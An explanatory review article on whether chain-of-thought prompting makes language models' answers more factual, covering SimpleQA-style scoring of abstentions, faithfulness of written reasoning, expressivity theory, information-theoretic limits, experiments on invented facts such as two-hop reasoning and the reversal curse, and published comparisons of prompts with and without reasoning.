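# Chain-of-thought prompting and sampling: does written reasoning make language models' answers more factual?

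## Direct answers, written reasoning and what counts as factual

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. The name comes from a 2022 paper by researchers at Google, who tried it on arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbol puzzles. Developers now train many models to write such steps without a special prompt. The technique clearly helps with arithmetic. It is harder to say whether it also makes answers to factual questions more reliable, partly because a model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions.

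### How an answer comes out of a model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The number 1854 might come out as "185" and then "4". At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A rule picks one of them, the program adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

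$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, use this set-up to separate two kinds of output. A direct answer contains only the answer. A chain of thought, or written reasoning, is a longer sequence from which a program has to extract the answer. If $q$ is the question, $c$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, a direct answer comes from $p(a \mid q)$. With reasoning, the model first draws $c$ from $p(c \mid q)$ and then $a$ from $p(a \mid q, c)$. The model is the same in both cases, and the only difference is the text it wrote before the answer.

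A model that answers without looking anything up has to draw its facts from its weights, the numbers set during training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this task closed-book question answering, after the exam in which students may not consult their notes. They further trained T5, a family of Google models, on questions and answers with no documents attached. On a test of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1 for the version with 220 million weights to 50.1 for the version with 11 billion. Extra training on filling in names and dates blanked out of Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 60.5. They also noted that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

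A more recent paper, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), compares models trained on ordinary text with models of the same size trained on anonymised text. On LAMA, a test of stored facts, a three-billion-weight model scored 40.3% when trained on ordinary text and 3.8% when trained on anonymised text. This leaves little doubt that the right answers come from facts learned in training. Written reasoning doesn't add to those facts. It might help a model recall a fact or infer another from what it learned, but it might equally lead the model to make something up confidently.

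### Four ways to get reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, hand-written reasoning and an answer. The model then follows the same pattern on a new question. One example asks whether a pear would sink in water. The direct answer is "no". The version with reasoning first says that a pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than water's, so the pear would float, and then answers "no". The written reasoning splits the question into recalling facts and drawing an inference from them. It also adds a possible source of error, since a misremembered density of 1.2 g/cm³ would lead to the opposite answer.

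One question in OpenAI's SimpleQA test is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer, Michio Sugeno, requires no calculation. Researchers call a question like this single-hop because it needs only one stored fact. Questions that require combining several facts, such as the pear question, are called multi-hop.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then fed all of that text back with a second prompt asking for the final answer. Accuracy depended a good deal on the wording. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the model scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with just "Let's think", and 17.5% with an irrelevant remark about a good restaurant nearby. It scored about the same as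 that last figure with no added phrase.

Changing how the program picks tokens can also produce reasoning. CoT decoding explores alternative first tokens without a reasoning prompt, and self-consistency samples several reasoned answers and takes the most common one. These methods leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas training alters them. Developers of reasoning models usually use reinforcement learning to make the model write at length before it answers, and some offer hybrid models that let users switch the reasoning on or off.

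### What the 2022 papers established

Wei and colleagues claimed gains on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks (such as joining the last letters of two names), but only for models of roughly 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. The largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On single-step problems, scores rose very little or fell. Kojima and colleagues got a similar gain on GSM8K without examples in the prompt, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

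The evidence was weaker for the tasks closest to factual recall. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that need several facts, like the one about the pear. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 75.6% on it with worked examples, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier system. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the gain was minimal. Kojima and colleagues saw no real gain on either test, and their StrategyQA results show how much these comparisons can depend on the wording of the answer prompt. With one wording, reasoning appears to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with another, accuracy is 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. Guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50%, so many of the direct answers behind the 12.7% were presumably in a form that the scoring program could not read.

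On CommonsenseQA, the same authors found that accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.6% when the model wrote out its reasoning. In one failure, the question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Asked directly, the model correctly picked "child's room". With reasoning, it wrote, without stating anything false, that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, but then concluded that the answer was "house".

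In the first paper, Wei and colleagues tested whether worked examples help only by making it easier for the model to get at what it learned in training. They had the model give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, and scores on GSM8K fell back to about the level of direct answering, so the reasoning had to come first to be of use. This is decent evidence about school maths, where the model needs very little stored knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a model that first writes down what it has stored about a person is then more likely to get that person's birthplace right. Wei and colleagues warned that nothing guarantees a correct chain of reasoning, and called improving factual generation "an open direction for future work". When Sprague and colleagues later pooled results from over 100 papers, the large gains from written reasoning were still mostly in maths and logic.

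### Right, wrong and declined

Maths tests usually treat every response that isn't correct as a failure, but a test of factuality should separate false statements from "I don't know", which does less harm. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, therefore uses three grades. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted", more commonly called an abstention, if it lacks the full answer but contradicts nothing. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, but a response that names Weghorst and tentatively mentions Virgil van Dijk as well is incorrect. A response that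 only suggests looking it up online counts as not attempted.

How factual a model's answers appear can depend heavily on the choice of measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions twice, once for direct answers and once for answers with reasoning.

| Measure (invented figures) | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
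| Declined | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 67% | 56% |
| F-score | 50% | 50% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 10 |

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rises by 5 points, while the wrong-answer rate, which several papers call the hallucination rate, rises by 15 points. Someone who looked only at the questions the model answered would find its answers less trustworthy than before. The same result could fairly be reported as showing that reasoning improves factuality or that it increases hallucination.

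The F-score in the table is the single number Wei and colleagues report for SimpleQA, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. With $c$ right answers out of $a$ attempts on $n$ questions, it equals $2c/(n+a)$. Here that is 80/160 for direct answers and 90/180 for reasoning, both 50%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can reward guessing. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, so a model at 50% gains from any guess with a better than one in four chance. In the invented example, reasoning led to 20 extra attempts and 5 extra right answers, exactly one in four, which is why the score did not change.

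They suggest a cleaner alternative that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducts $p$ points for a wrong answer. In the example, direct answering earns $40 - 20p$ and reasoning earns $45 - 35p$, so reasoning scores higher only when $p$ is less than 1/3. A penalty that small may be sensible for a pub quiz, but it is far too low for medical questions. Totals like these also hide changes to individual answers, since reasoning can turn some right answers wrong, as with the toy car, while correcting others.

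Real models differ in the same way. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of mid-2025 on a cleaned version of SimpleQA. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and answered 50.9% of all the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and answered 19.2% of all the questions correctly. By subtraction, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 44% of the questions and Opus 4 to about 16%. When they did answer, they were right almost equally often, 53.8% of the time for GPT-5 and 54.1% for Opus 4.

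Unlike the invented reasoning model, a real one may attempt fewer questions than a model that answers directly. In the original SimpleQA results, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, declined 9.2% of questions and got 48.1% wrong, while GPT-4o declined 1.0% and got 60.8% wrong. The two models also differ in their training, so we cannot attribute the gap to the written reasoning itself.

### The closed-book tests

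A few sets of questions recur throughout this research.

- TriviaQA: Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts.
- Natural Questions: Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took real, anonymised Google queries and had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages.
- EntityQuestions: Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, turned entries from the database Wikidata into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", covering 24 kinds of relation and many obscure names.
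- SimpleQA: 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses got it wrong.
- SimpleQA Verified: 1,000 questions that remained after Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when some Colombian municipality was founded) and questions whose sources conflict.

The three oldest sets were designed to test reading or document search. They become closed-book tests of memory when the experimenter withholds the documents, as Roberts and colleagues did with TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer set, FACTS Parametric, which includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, so the fact was probably in a model's training data.

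Haas and colleagues used a classifier to label their 1,000 questions and found that only 7.3% need several steps, such as how many years separated the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife in age. Breaking a problem into steps can therefore help with few of these questions, so any large gain from written reasoning must have another cause.

Grading can also distort the comparison. Roberts and colleagues reread 150 answers that a strict text match had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. One answer was marked wrong because it gave the actress Kate Mulgrew's full name, while the answer key had the short one. A method that makes answers wordier can therefore score lower without being less accurate. SimpleQA avoids most of this problem by using a language model as the grader.

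### True chains and faithful chains

The discussion so far treats written reasoning as a means to an answer, but people also read it and tend to take it as an account of how the model got there. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the usual definition, that an explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns that a faithful explanation is also different from a correct argument for the answer.

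Suppose a model would have answered "no" to the pear question without any written reasoning, perhaps because its training text mentioned floating pears, and the sentence about density played no part. Its chain is true but unfaithful. Suppose another model recalls a density of 1.2, works out from this that the pear sinks, and answers "yes". Its chain is false but faithful, because the false figure produced the answer. A chain can also be unfaithful by leaving out something that was causally important, and the instructions to models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) list this fault alongside stating what is not one's reasoning.

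Checking a chain against an encyclopedia will therefore catch the second pear example and miss the first. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information travels from the prompt into the reasoning and from there to the answer, and as unfaithful when some of it goes straight from the prompt to the answer. One way to test for this is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

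## What theory and models trained on invented facts predict

Nobody has a full list of the facts a commercial language model has stored, so when written reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, it is hard to tell whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. Some researchers avoid this problem by proving theorems about idealised models, and others by training models on facts about invented people and places, so that they know exactly which facts were in the training data. Their results suggest that reasoning should help a lot when a model has to do something with a fact, and much less when it only has to recall it.

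### More steps of computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another before the model picks a token. This limit stays the same however long the question is. Writing gets around it because the model reads back each token it has written, so the next pass through the layers can start from a result reached at the end of the previous one.

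Working out the final order of five cups after a series of two-cup swaps is a serial problem, because each swap acts on the arrangement left by the last. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can if it first writes $T$ tokens. Without those tokens, it can solve only problems suited to fast parallel computation, which excludes tracking a long list of swaps. They also trained transformers on rearrangements of this kind and on three other tasks. One of these, modular addition, suits parallel computation, and even very shallow models can do it. On the serial tasks, models that answered at once had to be very deep or failed altogether, while models that wrote out steps needed only a few layers.

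The number of written steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares this number with the length $n$ of the input. About $\log n$ steps add very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem where so few would help. A number of steps proportional to $n$ is enough to follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the cups. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Several of these comparisons rest on standard but unproven conjectures.

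Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had already proved results about what transformers cannot do without written steps and what they can do with them, for tasks such as arithmetic and linear equations. The general picture has held up since. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places essentially all known results for direct answers inside one small class of problems that can be solved in parallel. A transformer can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the length of its reasoning.

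All of this is about computation, not stored facts. In the cup problem, the question contains everything the model needs to work out the answer. A question like the one about Michio Sugeno's award requires no working out, only a name that the model either has in its weights or lacks. The proofs use written tokens as scratch memory for intermediate results, but that memory doesn't have to be written. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that run their layers repeatedly without writing anything, and cites a proof that these can match any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds.

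The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't explain why models have a good deal of trouble with questions about the birthplace of somebody's spouse. Such a question needs only two lookups, which ought to fit comfortably into 32 layers. The explanation has to come from how models learn facts.

### A ceiling on what reasoning can recover

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, analyse the problem in terms of storage. They borrow the idea of an "arbitrary fact", such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could infer from the question or from other facts. Formally, each question $c$ has a finite set $R_c$ of candidate answers, and the correct answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of them. The answers to different questions are independent, so learning a thousand birthdays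 doesn't help with the next one.

They consider any method that spends more computation and does nothing else. It puts queries to a trained model whose weights stay fixed, collects the responses and produces a final answer from them, without search or any other outside source. A long chain of thought fits this description, and so does self-consistency. Let $\hat p$ be the trained model, $T_k$ the transcript of $k$ queries and responses, and $\hat R$ the final answer. They form a chain:

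$$A \rightarrow \hat p \rightarrow T_k \rightarrow \hat R$$

The truth can reach the transcript only by way of the model. Each query depends on the question and the transcript so far, and each response depends on the model and the query, so once training has fixed the model, nothing more about the truth can get in. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

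$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;T_k \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. However long the model reasons, its final answer can't carry more information about the stranger's birthday than its weights do.

Fano's inequality, another standard result, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are $m$ possible answers and $I$ now stands for the information in the weights,

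$$\Pr[\hat R \neq A \mid c] \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

With 1,000 possible answers and logarithms to base 2, $\log m$ is about 9.97 bits. A model with no information about the answer must be wrong at least $1 - 1/9.97$ of the time, or about 90%. With 3 bits of information, it must be wrong at least $1 - 4/9.97$ of the time, or about 60%.

These figures overstate how often the model could be right. Someone guessing blindly among 1,000 answers is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound allows a model that knows nothing to be right a hundred times as often as is actually possible. Nearly all of the slack comes from one step in the proof, which replaces the uncertainty about whether the answer is right (tiny, in this case) with its largest possible value, one bit. A yes/no question has at most one bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the bound on the error rate falls to zero. The bound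 is tighter for the 3-bit figure. A model that had learned 30% of such facts perfectly and none of the rest would have about 3 bits on average and would be right 30% of the time, while the bound allows 40%.

Many real questions are not arbitrary in this sense. A surname is a clue to a birthplace, so a model could do fairly well by guessing the most likely country. Zhao and colleagues cover such cases by replacing the assumption that all answers are equally likely with the actual uncertainty in the answer. The bound weakens as the answer gets easier to guess.

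They call a question information-limited when the weights hold little about the answer. A question is compute-limited when the weights hold enough but the model fails to extract or use it, and more reasoning can help in that case. Many questions are a mix, such as a science question that requires recalling a principle and then applying it. To illustrate the difference, they gave GPT-5-mini hard research questions. More reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% with a search tool but did not change it without one. However, a search tool also brings in new information, so this doesn't test whether reasoning can improve recall.

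The theorem doesn't rule that out, because it compares the final answer with the weights, and a direct answer is only one way of querying the weights. If a direct answer misses a stored fact, reasoning that happens to produce the right cue could still retrieve it, even for a single-hop question. Nobody can calculate $I$ for a real model, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how many stored facts direct answers miss.

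The more questions a model attempts without information about the answers, the more it must get wrong. If it has no information on questions with 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. It will therefore get at least 30% of all the questions wrong if it attempts 40% of them, and at least 90% wrong if it attempts them all. Experiments are needed to determine whether longer reasoning makes a model attempt more questions.

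### Recalling a fact and using it

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made sure that the facts they tested were stored in the models' weights. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained small models from scratch on five reworded and reshuffled versions of each biography. The trained models could give almost everyone's birth date and the majors of 98% of people.

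Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on questions that use those facts, such as whether someone was born in an even month. For majors, they made up a "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 (communications got 28 and music 99) and asked which of two people had the luckier major, or by how much. The training questions covered only some of the people, and the test questions covered others whose biographies the models had also read. Some models answered directly, while others first wrote down the fact they needed, such as "October".

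| Accuracy (%), Allen-Zhu and Li | People in training questions | Guessing | Answer at once | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Who has the luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| Luckier by how much? | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

On majors, the models that answered at once did barely better than chance, although they could name nearly everyone's major when asked. Writing down each person's major before answering fixed this. On the even-month question, training partly made up for the missing written step, but the models needed thousands of examples to learn what amounts to sorting twelve months into two groups.

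Mixing examples of both kinds into the training barely improved immediate answers (55.0% on which major was luckier), and padding the answer with meaningless dots made no difference. Accuracy depended on whether the model wrote the right fact. In the first row of the table, the models got the month right 91.0% of the time. Guessing in all the other cases would have given them a score of 95.5%, close to the actual 94.2%.

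A model that correctly gave "October 2, 1996" as a birth date could still fail when asked for the year alone, because the month and day always came before the year in its training text. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a direct answer can miss something the weights contain. But it's a rather special case, since the model only had to recite the date in its usual order to get to the year.

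Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in GPT-4. They tested it on people with Wikipedia biographies whose birth dates it could give 99% of the time. When it had to say which of two people was born earlier without writing down the dates, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing out the sum, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Allen-Zhu and Li offer this result only as an illustration because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. The model is also now several generations old.

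### Two facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the smallest possible multi-hop question. They invented 693 triples, each containing a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For 450 triples, they trained models on the two separate facts and on the combined question, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, they trained models on the separate facts only. For example, the models learn from one training example that Russ's wife is Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They are then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

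The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. All four learned the separate facts, and they answered the combined questions well when they wrote out the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The order in which the model stores the facts does not seem to explain the failure. If the model finds the spouse in layer 20 and birthplaces are in layer 10, it finds the name too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into the lower layers of one of the open models and the birthplaces into higher ones. This made almost no difference, and neither did extra training that pushed the model to represent the spouse's name internally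 before answering.

They suspect instead that the model learns the name in one role and needs it in another. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but looking up Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and the internal form that works for output may not work for input. Written reasoning removes this problem because a name the model has written becomes an input for everything that follows.

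Models could, however, combine the two facts without written reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document or both were in the prompt. They could also sometimes do it when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, a model could sometimes directly name the creator of her favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model got the invented fact right more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the combined question correctly about 20% of the time, less than a third of what its knowledge of the separate facts would have allowed.

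Two papers support the idea of a mismatch and suggest that developers may be able to remove it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in the failed cases the lower layers form a usable representation of the intermediate name, but the upper layers have mostly learned to turn such names into outputs. A training method that lets the model reuse its own circuitry improved results substantially. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failures to fine-tuning, which stores a fact "as an answer to be said" when the second lookup requires an entity to read. The model combined facts stored in a form it could read more often than facts it already knew.

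If this is right, the advantage of written reasoning on two-hop questions depends partly on how developers teach models facts, and it could shrink. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap was already narrowing in larger models on questions about real people and places. They also point out that a large model's training data may have contained the answers to many two-hop questions, which is why they used invented facts.

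### Facts learned in one direction

A chain of lookups is useful only if the model can recall each fact in the direction the chain needs. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. Some put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne") and others put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), with 30 facts of each kind and 30 wordings of each fact. When given a description and asked for the name, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen with the description first and 0% of the time for facts it had seen with the name first.

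The model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so a method that looked for traces of the answer among its less likely outputs would have found none. More data, more wordings and other model sizes didn't help. Models can, however, easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues then asked models about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent in each pair, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Training to protect private individuals might have kept GPT-4 from answering, but models without that training showed the same pattern.

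Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same thing in models trained on invented biographies. When given all of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name, the models scored close to zero unless some of the attributes had come before the name in training. GPT-4 correctly gave the next sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time.

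Reversed questions are hard for both theories to explain. By Zhao and colleagues' definition they are compute-limited, since the answer is in the weights and could be found by asking the model for every celebrity's mother until Mary Lee Pfeiffer came up. But no intermediate fact leads from the mother to the son, so a model has to generate candidates by some other route and check them. Sometimes such a route exists. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing out the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because Bible texts online have numbers both before and after each verse, whereas sentences in a novel aren't numbered. Later tests on real reasoning models do show some recovery on reversed questions.

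Several replies trace the failure to left-to-right training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes it partly to the training objective, and *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, is immune. Allen-Zhu and Li object that models like BERT are worse at recalling facts even in the forward direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn to fill in masked words, and cautions that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid reversal. For example, "Tom is a pianist" doesn't imply that the pianist someone asks about is Tom.

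### Reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

In the experiments on invented facts, the models that benefited from written reasoning had usually seen examples of the right kind of reasoning in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues studied models that had not, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025; published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in 2026). They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one.

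The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations they had seen in training. In one test, the training data covered every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice. When asked to do that, the models wrote the correct intermediate step in 100% of cases but the correct answer in only 0.01%. In another test, models that had learned the two operations in one order were asked to apply them in the other. They got every answer right but none of the reasoning, because they kept using the order they knew, which gives the same result. A reader who checked only the written steps would have accepted nearly all the wrong answers in the first test and rejected all the right ones in the second.

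Zhao, Tan and colleagues argue from this that written reasoning reproduces patterns from training and becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond them. They support this with a theorem in which the expected error on test questions is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and test data. This upper limit allows for failure on unfamiliar questions but does not show that a model must fail, and it applies equally to direct answers. The failures were also easy to correct, since adding a tiny share of the missing tasks to the training data (about 0.015%) let the models learn them quickly.

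It is hard to know how much of this carries over to large models. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and the study also includes fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion. The narrow training probably matters more than the models' size. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn them as separate steps that it can recombine, whereas the training data of large models includes worked solutions to a very wide range of problems. It is also unclear which factual questions would count as unfamiliar to a large model.

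Experiments with small models can still show that a failure is possible, and often what causes it, because the experimenters chose every training example. These experiments showed that a model can write correct steps but be unable to finish, which nobody could have established with a model trained on most of the internet. They can't show how often that happens when someone asks a large model about a real person's birthplace. To measure that, researchers have to ask large models real questions with and without written reasoning and count the errors.

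## Comparisons of prompts with and without reasoning

The simplest way to test whether written reasoning makes answers more factual is to keep the model and the questions the same and change only the prompt. One prompt tells the model to answer immediately, and the other tells it to think step by step first. Researchers have published well over a thousand such comparisons, but few involve questions that a model must answer from memory.

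### The published record up to 2024

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found 110 that tested the same model on the same task with and without a reasoning prompt, and took 1,218 comparisons from them, covering 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts of one kind, they kept the best score. They left out methods that run the model many times, such as self-consistency, because these use much more computation than a direct answer.

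Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. Across the other 11 categories, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Several of the largest gains in those categories were on tests that involve maths or logic, such as a spatial reasoning test that mainly requires the model to count steps.

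The survey's findings about facts are harder to interpret. One of its 11 categories is encyclopedic knowledge, which Sprague and colleagues define as expert-level knowledge beyond common sense, "usually in an open-book setting". Most of these tests therefore supply documents for the model to read. The survey groups closed-book question answering with reading comprehension in another category. The two categories were not among the three that gained most, but neither isolates what a model can recall from its weights.

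### Twenty tests on fourteen models

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used greedy decoding throughout. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 14 models.

| Type of question | Direct (%) | With reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
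| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" includes murder mysteries and law-school entrance questions. "Knowledge" consists of four sets of multiple-choice exam questions: an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC), a test of many academic and professional subjects (MMLU), and a harder version of MMLU (MMLU Pro). MMLU Pro gained about 10 points on average, while the other three sets gained between 1 and 3, so the overall gain of 4.2 points is weaker evidence that reasoning helps with facts than it appears.

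To find out which questions accounted for the gain, Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that predicts when reasoning helps. The best they found was an equals sign in the question or the model's response, which nearly always means the model is calculating something. They report that such questions account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. Even in subjects that don't sound mathematical, such as business, scores rose mostly because some questions involve calculations.

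The 95% figure is near the top of the range, though. For individual models, the share of the MMLU gain that came from questions with an equals sign varied from 10% (Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023) to 100% (a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2). For GPT-4o it was 58%. If we add up the gains of all 14 models, the share is about 57% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU Pro. On MMLU, reasoning raised accuracy by roughly 20 points on the tenth of questions with an equals sign, and by a little under 2 points on the rest. It's unclear whether the small gain on questions without visible maths came from helping the models recall facts or draw inferences from them.

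Part of the gain on the knowledge tests also comes from answers that the scoring program could not read. Sprague and colleagues adapted their program to each model and dataset, but it still failed to find an answer in some responses. On the harder ARC set, reasoning appears to raise GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 82.6% to 93.3%. However, the program could not read 10.0% of the direct answers, while it could read all of the answers with reasoning. If it counted unreadable answers as wrong, which seems likely, nearly the whole gain may come from the format of the answers. Kojima and colleagues' results on StrategyQA had the same problem on a larger scale.

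Sprague and colleagues tried four versions of the reasoning prompt on a small Llama 3.1 model and saw little difference on average, whereas the exact wording had mattered much more for Kojima and colleagues. Adding worked examples changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which tasks benefited.

A further experiment tested why reasoning helps with maths. A model first wrote a short program as a plan for solving each problem, then used it to find the answer. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1% when it answered directly, 42.2% when it wrote the plan and then answered immediately, and 94.7% when it worked through the plan step by step. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from writing out the intermediate results rather than from planning. On a version of the test with larger numbers, the same model scored 49.7% when it worked through the plan itself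 and 68.0% when a Python interpreter ran the plan.

This fits the theoretical results, in which written steps help when each one builds on the last. Sprague and colleagues give a similar explanation for the small gains on StrategyQA, where a question may require several steps but none is difficult.

### Multiple choice and extra computation

Of the 20 datasets, 12 are multiple choice and three more offer fixed answers such as "true", "false" and "unknown". Only the other five let the model answer in its own words, and three of those are maths tests.

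Multiple-choice questions may make reasoning look more useful for recall than it is, because a model can use reasoning to rule out wrong options. For example, a model that has to pick the winner of a 2010 award from four names may not remember who won, but it can write down what it knows about each candidate and rule out one who died in 1995 and another who worked in a different field. It couldn't do this if the question didn't list the candidates.

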